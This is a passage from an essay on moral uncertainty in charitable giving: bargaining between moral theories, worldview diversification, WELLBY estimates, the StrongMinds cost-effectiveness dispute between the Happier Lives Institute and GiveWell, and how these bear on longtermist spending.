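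Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, made Plant's version precise and called it the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each representative owns a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in the theory. If they can't agree, they each spend their share on their own favourite option. This outcome is the disagreement point, *d*, and nobody accepts a deal that is worse by their own lights. With two theories, the representatives choose the option *a* that maximises the product of their gains:

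(CW₁(a) − CW₁(d)) × (CW₂(a) − CW₂(d))

CW₁ and CW₂ are choiceworthiness under the first and second theories. The formula comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proved that only this solution meets four plausible conditions for fair bargaining. It favours equal gains. For example, a deal worth 4 to each side scores 16, while a deal worth 2 to one and 6 to the other scores 12.

In the paper's main example, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility charity, a contraception charity or malaria nets, in proportions *f*, *c* and *m*. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that:

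CW₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m

CW₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative spends half the money on their favourite, the result scores 0 under both theories, no better than doing nothing. The product of their gains is 9m² − 100(f − c)², where m is the share of the money spent on nets and f and c are the shares spent on the two favourites. This product is highest when all the money goes to nets, which gives each representative a gain of 3 even though nets are neither's first choice.

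Multiplying every value in CW₂ by ten makes the product ten times larger for every option, so the best option stays the same. The representatives therefore don't need an exchange rate between theories, and a theory doesn't gain influence by assigning larger stakes. Credences matter because they set the disagreement point. If Jane were 60% confident in total utilitarianism, the same formula would give about 88% to nets and 12% to the fertility charity.

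The theory is less convincing when a choice is all or nothing. Suppose someone has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% that she must not. The representatives of these two views have no deal to make. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing him, but disagree about whether this is plausible. Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery. That protects the man, but it ignores the stakes whenever the representatives can't reach a deal. Plant made the same complaint about following the most likely theory.

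### How far does this limit longtermism?

Bargaining between moral theories could justify how Open Philanthropy, the large effective-altruist grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, divides its money. It puts significant resources behind each worldview it finds plausible, which it calls worldview diversification. A funder might also diversify because the best opportunities in any field run out. But if existential-risk work remained the better buy however much the funder spent, a committed total utilitarian would stop diversifying, while a funder who bargained between theories would continue.

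The justification is only partial because, as Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, Open Philanthropy's worldviews combine moral and factual beliefs. Bargaining between moral theories doesn't explain why a funder who is unsure about the probability of an AI catastrophe should split the money instead of using a best estimate.

Bargaining does not refute longtermism. Under bargaining, a donor with 95% credence in theories that support longtermism would still give £950 of her £1,000 to longtermist causes. Anyone with some credence in such theories should give those causes something, and Plant says longtermists may count this as "a victory of sorts".

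Future people may also be able to get more than their share of the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Her utilitarian representative cares much more about the money, and her common-sense representative cares much more about not killing. They agree that she should let the two die and give the whole million to reducing extinction risk.

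If Jenny took the decisions one at a time, there would be no such deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is a problem that the answer depends on how many decisions she considers together. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should consider every plan she can decide on now, which here includes both decisions, and they welcome the deal. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that a donor's credence in longtermist theories doesn't limit how much longtermism receives, because the amount depends on what else the representatives have to trade.

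### Should money follow credence?

A commenter on Plant's post objected that he should derive the proportional split rather than assume it. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, credences determine each theory's bargaining power, and the resulting split need not be proportional. Plant answered that it is natural to give 80% of your resources to a theory you are 80% confident in, but much less natural to give it 80% of the "bargaining power".

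Many donors do share that intuition, but the £600 and £400 follow directly from the starting shares, so they can't be evidence for those shares. Only the theory's other advantages, such as avoiding fanaticism, can persuade someone who doesn't already find splitting attractive.

Dividing a theory into variants with the same aims doesn't change the proportional split, because the variants' shares add up to the original share, but it can change the result of a bargain. The marketplace formula counts every representative's gain equally, whatever the donor's credence in their theory. If we split Jane's total utilitarianism into two identical theories with 25% credence each, the formula would multiply three gains instead of two, and about 1% of her money would move from nets to the fertility charity. The effect is small here, but it shouldn't exist. Weighting each gain by credence, as Greaves and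 Cotton-Barratt do, would remove it.

### Learning and changing your mind

Plant worries that bargaining undervalues moral information. If studying ethics seems likely to reduce a donor's confidence in one theory, that theory's representative will oppose it. Suppose an oracle offers, for a fee, to tell a donor who finds two moral theories equally likely which one is correct. It seems she should accept, but if each theory's representative expects an even chance of winning or losing everything, neither has a reason to pay.

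Another commenter had a good answer. Each representative is certain of their own theory, so each expects the oracle to agree with them. With £1,000 at stake, both would accept any fee below £500, since they expect to end up controlling more than they do now. Plant objected that the representatives would also know that nobody would change their mind. The commenter replied that nobody has to, as long as the donor gives her money to whichever theory the oracle endorses.

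Deals about uncertain facts raise a harder problem. Suppose a donor thinks the future will probably be modest in size but might be vast. Her total-view representative agrees to give up all influence if the future is modest, in return for control of all the money if it is vast. If the future turns out to be modest, the person-affecting representative controls all the money, even though more is at stake on the total view and the donor may think that view more likely to be correct.

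One proposed solution is to honour only the deals that the representatives would have made had they known what the donor knows now. The total-view representative would then keep a share. But this would rule out bets on uncertain facts, which are among the deals from which both sides would expect to gain most.

### Are moral and factual uncertainty different?

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, argue that we should treat moral uncertainty as we treat factual uncertainty. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of decisions under factual uncertainty, a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can also dominate a decision. They say that if we accept this result under factual uncertainty, we should accept it under moral uncertainty too.

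Plant replies by comparing two choices. In the first, you can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. He thinks taking the gamble isn't a mistake. In the second, you can save one life or convert someone to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. If it is true, a saved soul is worth a billion lives. He thinks choosing the conversion is a mistake, because you are almost sure it achieves nothing of value.

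The second example is badly chosen. Whether a soul will suffer eternal damnation is largely a question of fact, so if conversion is the wrong choice, that seems to count against expected utility theory as much as against its moral counterpart. Kaczmarek and colleagues give better reasons for treating the two differently, though they don't claim that these settle the matter. Different moral theories may not measure value on a shared scale, as dollars do for wins and losses at a casino, and looking for a good compromise seems more attractive in ethics than looking for a good gamble.

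Bargaining also limits fanaticism only between theories, not within them. If the total-view representative maximises expected value, she might spend her whole £600 on a one-in-a-billion chance of an astronomically good future.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund (CCF), which pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its first round paid out more than $700,000, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*. At launch, the fund's model contained 14 worldviews, each combining moral commitments with attitudes to risk and the far future.

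Plant says the model uses the moral marketplace under the name "proportional allocation", but that can't be the whole method, because Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a weighted average of six ways of combining worldviews, including Nash bargaining and maximising expected choiceworthiness. The choice of method matters because Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* reports that such methods give profoundly different results even when the beliefs and facts are the same.

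Staff at Rethink Priorities explained that giving real weight to effects more than 500 years away makes work on catastrophic risks score extremely high. Five of the 14 worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, give no weight to effects beyond 100 years. Keeping these worldviews separate helps keep far-future effects from determining the whole allocation.

Plant praised the project in autumn 2026 but doubted that the 14 theories were the right division. He compares moral theories to LEGO, built by taking a position in each ethical debate. Ideally every combination would get its own share, but he estimates there are about 6,000. He suggests considering only the debates that affect where the money goes, though he admits he hasn't fully worked this out.

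He also criticises the CCF for leaving out the Happier Lives Institute's fund, and acknowledges some self-interest in raising this. On his reading of the marketplace, donors should support each project in proportion to their credence that it is the best. He asks whether Rethink Priorities gives no credence to the idea that human welfare consists in happiness. Rethink Priorities says that a fund's absence isn't a judgement on its cost-effectiveness, and that it left out many strong funds for lack of capacity. It plans to vet a mental-health funding circle but doesn't list the institute's fund.

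Plant is right that a fund outside the model gets nothing, whatever the reason. But his maxim goes further than the theory he published. We might be unsure which project is best because we are unsure which moral theory is correct or because we are unsure of the facts, and only moral uncertainty gives a theory its own share of the money. A representative who cared only about human happiness would give her share to the fund she expected to increase it most. That could be the institute's fund, but she would need evidence of what its charities achieve.

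## What would Plant fund instead, and how strong is the evidence for it?

Plant would fund whatever makes people happiest for the money, and he thinks the best way to find out what does is to ask people how they feel. His institute's first recommendation was StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Africa with group therapy. Critics soon found serious problems with the analysis, and the institute now thinks a donation to StrongMinds does about half as much good as it first told donors.

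### Counting happiness

Subjective wellbeing means people's own reports of how happy they are or how satisfied they are with their lives. Some surveys ask people how they feel at the moment, and others ask them to rate their lives overall from 0 to 10. The institute converts the answers into wellbeing-adjusted life-years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point rise on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year.

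Suppose therapy raises a woman's life satisfaction from 4 to 5 for one year and to 4.5 for the next, after which it returns to 4. She gains 1.5 WELLBYs. If her treatment costs $50, then $1,000 pays for 20 courses of treatment and produces 30 WELLBYs.

This sum assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone, and that a step from 2 to 3 is worth the same as a step from 7 to 8. In his thesis, Plant argues that it is broadly reasonable to treat different people's scores as comparable, though we can't be certain. He also thinks the alternatives are worse. Standard health measures rely on people's guesses about how bad an illness would be, and psychologists have found that we guess badly. We overrate hardships that are easy to picture, such as poverty, and forget that people adapt to some misfortunes but not others.

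Plant found that mental illness stood out in the survey evidence as a major cause of unhappiness, and that effective altruists had overlooked it. In the last chapter of his thesis, he made a first rough comparison between StrongMinds and eight charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities for donors. StrongMinds looked roughly on a par with those that improve lives, but he couldn't say how it compared with those that save lives. That depended on the neutral point, the score at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

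### What is a saved life worth?

GiveWell sets out how the institute values the work of the Against Malaria Foundation. On average, someone who would have died of malaria at 20 lives to 70 instead, with a life satisfaction of 4.95. The gain from preventing a death is therefore:

(4.95 − neutral point) × 50 years

The institute assumed that preventing a death costs $3,000. It also added 6.4 WELLBYs per $1,000 for the grief families avoid and the extra income people earn.

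| Neutral point | WELLBYs per death prevented | WELLBYs per $1,000 spent on nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 247.5 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 222.5 | 81 |
| 2 | 147.5 | 56 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 39 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 6 |

Moving the neutral point doesn't change the value of therapy, because therapy makes lives better rather than longer. At the institute's current estimate of 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, StrongMinds does more good than nets if the neutral point is above about 2.9. On the Epicurean view that death is no loss to the person who dies, only the 6.4 WELLBYs for grief and income remain, and nets do slightly less good than giving poor people cash.

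Nobody knows where the neutral point is. Putting it at 0 implies that no life can be bad, while putting it at 5 implies that saving many of the world's poorest people harms them. In one survey of people GiveWell's charities might help, Kenyan respondents rated their lives at 2.3 on average. Plant thinks the idea that some of these lives are below neutral is less absurd than it sounds, since we give aid partly because we believe very poor people suffer. But he adds that their lives may improve, or that they may be happier than they are satisfied with their lives. If we lower the average score from 4.95 to 2.3 and keep a neutral point of 0.5, nets produce about 36 WELLBYs per $1,000 instead of 81, so the average score matters as much as the neutral point.

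### Open Philanthropy's exchange rate

Large funders have to make the same comparison. Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, examined how the grantmaker weighs income against years of life. The framework covers only grants for global health and wellbeing. Open Philanthropy makes longtermist grants from a separate budget, so Plant's review is not an argument about the far future.

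Under the framework, a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. Open Philanthropy values raising 100 people's incomes by 1% at $50,000. It doubled its value for a year of healthy life from $50,000 to $100,000, so one healthy year is now worth as much as a 1% rise in income for 200 people.

Plant found that Open Philanthropy's reasons for these numbers are inconsistent. It cites life-satisfaction surveys to support its treatment of income, but for the value of a year of life it also relies on how people trade money against the risk of death, which reveals what they would choose rather than how they feel. Such choices may be badly informed. In the survey that included the Kenyan respondents, only about a third of people correctly said that a 1 in 100 risk of death is larger than a 2 in 1,000 risk. Estimates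 based on such choices value an extra year of life at anywhere from less than a tenth of a year's income to more than 25 years' income, so Plant considers Open Philanthropy's choice of two years' income largely arbitrary.

In its other calculation, Open Philanthropy assumed a neutral point without defending it. It estimated that someone near the poverty line would need 64 times their income to go from 4 to 8 on the life-satisfaction scale, and treated this as a doubling of wellbeing, worth as much as an extra year of life. But 8 is twice as good as 4 only if the neutral point is 0. If it is 5, the person has gone from 1 point below neutral to 3 points above it.

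Open Philanthropy adopted GiveWell's weights for the badness of death at different ages, which come mostly from a survey of GiveWell's donors. It took no position on population ethics, but Plant argues that it can't avoid taking one. Research for GiveWell suggests that about one fewer child is born for every two lives its charities save. This might halve the value of saving lives on the total view but makes no difference on a person-affecting view, so a funder who ignores the missing births implicitly sides with the person-affecting view.

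Plant recommended that Open Philanthropy state its assumptions and, since it already practises worldview diversification, fund work based on more than one set of assumptions. He suggested four worldviews, combining two ways of measuring wellbeing with two accounts of why death is bad. He said at least one of the measures should be subjective wellbeing.

Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, replied online that the organization's worldviews mix facts, values and method rather than being sets of philosophical assumptions, and that adding more worldviews has real drawbacks. He called a neutral point of 5 "somewhere between unreasonable and unconscionable", and thought taking Plant's criticisms seriously would lead to more spending on children's lives and farm animals, not on mental health. Plant had argued only that the neutral point was an open question, not that it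 was 5. Another commenter, John Halstead, mentioned an unpublished study in which British respondents put it at 2.

Berger's point about animals was stronger. Someone who thinks only happiness matters has good reason to worry about the billions of animals on factory farms, and animals can't answer surveys about how satisfied they are. He also noted that a child who survives may have children of her own, so the total view could make saving lives more valuable rather than less. Plant answered that if population ethics could raise or lower the estimate, Open Philanthropy should work out which.

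### The StrongMinds dispute

In *Our 2022 charity recommendation* (2022), the Happier Lives Institute chose StrongMinds as its recommendation for donors and judged it more cost-effective than cash transfers, deworming pills and mosquito nets in almost all cases. It estimated that StrongMinds produced 77 WELLBYs per $1,000, compared with 8 for GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor people.

That Christmas, a forum user called Simon_M published *StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet*. StrongMinds kept reporting that its patients' scores on a depression questionnaire fell by 13 points, but in its own comparison with untreated people, who also improved, therapy accounted for a fall of only 4.5. People may have joined when they felt unusually bad, or exaggerated their symptoms because they expected cash or goods. In early trials, the staff who led the therapy also asked the questions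 afterwards, and StrongMinds later cut its estimated recovery rate from 95% to about 85%. The research director of Founders Pledge, which also recommends charities, replied that StrongMinds was still about six times as good as cash, though not competitive with GiveWell's top charities.

The post mostly did not address the institute's own analysis. Plant said the institute gave StrongMinds' data little weight and relied on a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials. GiveWell examined that analysis in March 2023 and estimated 17 WELLBYs per $1,000.

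| | Institute | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Initial effect on depression, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extra discount for biased answers, publication bias and lower quality at scale | None | × 0.51 |
| Multiplier for how long the effect lasts | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Multiplier for benefits to the household | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Life-satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| WELLBYs per person treated | 13.2 | 1.8 |
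| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

The largest single difference concerns the patient's family. The institute assumed that each of about five other household members gained 53% as much as the patient, so most of the estimated benefit went to people who had no therapy. Its evidence was three studies of families in which a child was seriously ill or had been in a car accident. Such families may benefit more than most from therapy, and GiveWell guessed 15% instead. One of the three studies had found that parents became more depressed, but the institute had recorded an improvement. After James Snowden pointed this out, the institute lowered its figure to 38%.

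GiveWell also doubted that the benefits of a four-to-eight-week course would last as long as the institute thought. It worried that patients would tell interviewers what they wanted to hear, that journals were more likely to publish successful trials, and that a large programme would be less effective than a carefully run trial. GiveWell admitted that many of its discounts were guesses, and its estimate ranged from 3 to 57 WELLBYs per $1,000.

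GiveWell's best guess was that StrongMinds was 2.3 times as cost-effective as cash transfers but only about 25% as cost-effective as additional funding for GiveWell's top charities. The latter figure was about 20% when GiveWell used its standard health measure instead of WELLBYs, so on its assumptions, measuring happiness directly made little difference to the comparison. Most of the disagreement was about the effects of therapy rather than whether to use people's reports of how they feel.

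In the Happier Lives Institute's *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023), Plant welcomed GiveWell's use of happiness data but objected to how many subjective discounts it applied. The institute thought the evidence clearly supported only 5% of the total reduction from these discounts. It was sympathetic to another 45% but unsure of the size, disagreed with the 35% that concerned households, and thought the evidence didn't support the remaining 15%, which concerned duration. It also complained that GiveWell had compared therapy with nets using a neutral point of 0.5 and the deprivation account of death, assumptions especially favourable to saving lives. This complaint is fair, but it helps StrongMinds less than it seems to, because at GiveWell's figure of 17 WELLBYs, therapy beats nets on the deprivation account only if the neutral point is above about 4.3.

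Lewis, who had earlier estimated how much reducing extinction risk would benefit people alive today, made a more damaging criticism. He found that unregistered trials in the institute's meta-analysis reported effects about three times as large as registered ones. Registering a trial publicly before running it makes it harder for researchers to hide a failure or change the measure of success. Small trials also tended to report larger effects than big ones, a common sign of publication bias. The institute had recorded one trial of 314 people as having only 31 and listed its effect as 1.79 standard deviations, while Lewis calculated about 0.5.

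Lewis also tested the institute's model by setting the effect of psychotherapy in the wider literature to zero. The model still rated StrongMinds about seven times as good as cash. Plant replied that a result which survives such large changes should make us more confident in therapy. But this result should make us less confident, because if similar therapies did nothing, we ought to suspect that the few trials reporting huge effects were wrong.

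Lewis accused the institute of bias because its mistakes consistently favoured StrongMinds. Plant answered that it had worked in good faith, that errors and corrections are a normal part of research, and that a small, transparent newcomer attracts more scrutiny than other evaluators. Outsiders can't easily judge the institute's intentions. But another commenter complained that its donor page still showed 77 WELLBYs more than four months after it learned of the error about households, which was a bad lapse for an organisation whose job is to give advice.

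### What the institute recommends now

The Happier Lives Institute's estimate for StrongMinds fell to 62 WELLBYs per $1,000 after the institute corrected the household error, then to 30 when it published a new analysis in November 2023. A year later the institute raised the estimate to 40, or 5.3 times as good as cash, where it remains. The new meta-analysis covers 84 trials with about 25,000 participants. It excludes outliers and the trials most at risk of bias, and adjusts for publication bias.

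GiveWell's guesses were close to the Happier Lives Institute's July 2025 estimates. The institute estimates that treating one person produces 1.80 WELLBYs, the same as GiveWell's 2023 figure, and that other household members gain 16% as much as the patient, compared with GiveWell's 15%. The match is partly luck, since the programme and the evidence have both changed. Almost all of the remaining gap between 40 and 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 comes from the cost of treatment, which the institute now puts at $45 and GiveWell put at $105.

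The best evidence on StrongMinds itself is still weak. A randomised trial in Uganda by Sarah Baird and colleagues, published in 2024, found only a small effect. The institute gives the trial only 20% of the weight in its estimate because the therapy was led by inexperienced young people and offered to adolescents, 44% of whom attended no sessions, whereas StrongMinds mainly treats adults. These are good reasons not to rely on the trial alone, but a better one is still needed, and StrongMinds is raising money for a new trial.

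StrongMinds' cost per patient has continued to fall, reaching $23 in 2024, according to the Happier Lives Institute (2025). The Institute calculates that a cost of $20 would mean 90 WELLBYs per $1,000, assuming the cheaper therapy works as well. But StrongMinds now treats people entirely through partners, including teachers and community health workers, and has cut the number of sessions, so this higher estimate needs testing before donors can rely on it.

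In late 2026, the Happier Lives Institute's *How we vet charities* lists two Top Charities, StrongMinds and Friendship Bench. Friendship Bench provides counselling in Zimbabwe for $16.50 a person and produces an estimated 49 WELLBYs per $1,000. Two "Promising" charities have higher estimates but weaker evidence. Taimaka, which treats malnourished children in Nigeria, produces an estimated 66 WELLBYs per $1,000. The estimate for Pure Earth's project to remove lead from cosmetics in Ghana is 105, but this is a forecast that over 9 million children will each gain about 0.025 WELLBYs.

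Top Charities are supposed to have "moderate or strong" evidence, but the Happier Lives Institute's *Charity evaluations* rates the evidence for both as "low to moderate". The institute says its grading is stringent. It also says its estimates usually fall with further scrutiny, which is a good reason to treat the estimates of 66 and 105 with caution.

The case for giving to poor countries is much more secure than the ranking of these four charities. In its chapter of the World Happiness Report (2025), the institute compared charities around the world by WELLBYs per dollar and found that the best did 100 to 1,000 times as much good as a typical charity in a rich country. Even if its estimate for StrongMinds were four times too high, a donation there would still do far more good than most donations.

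### Can better therapy answer a longtermist?

The StrongMinds dispute changed how much good we should expect from one charity, and how far we should trust the institute's numbers without checking them. It has no bearing on whether future people count. A longtermist could accept all the institute's WELLBY estimates and still argue that a better measure of present happiness can't settle a comparison with the far future.

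In Plant's "Poverty or Robots" example, a donor who maximises expected choiceworthiness gives everything to existential risk if her credence in the total view is above 1 in 300. If the poverty charity gives out cash and she switches to a therapy charity that is 5.3 times as good, the threshold rises only to about 1 in 57.

We can also measure the benefit of reducing extinction risk in WELLBYs. In Lewis's simplest calculation, $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If each year of life is worth 4.45 WELLBYs, as in the calculation for nets that sets the neutral point at 0.5, people already alive gain about 1 WELLBY per $1,000, far below the 40 per $1,000 for StrongMinds. Counting 100 billion future people who each live 70 years adds about 31 WELLBYs per $1,000, and counting a trillion instead adds about 310.

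Plant needs one of his philosophical or practical premises to keep therapy ahead of the larger figure. He could argue that people who will exist only if humanity survives don't count, or that nobody can reliably affect the far future. The second argument would challenge the larger figure because that figure depends on surviving one danger now leading to all those later generations. Internal bargaining would protect a share of the money for therapy without either premise, but it wouldn't make therapy more cost-effective on the total view.

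Even the first premise isn't enough if AI is as dangerous as some people believe. On the commenter's assumptions, which imply a cost of $125 per life saved, spending $1,000 on AI safety produces more than 1,000 WELLBYs, counting only people alive today. Even if that figure is halved because the disaster could be decades away, the spending is still over ten times as good as giving to StrongMinds. Plant would then have to show that reducing the risk costs more than the commenter assumes, or defend the Epicurean view of death.
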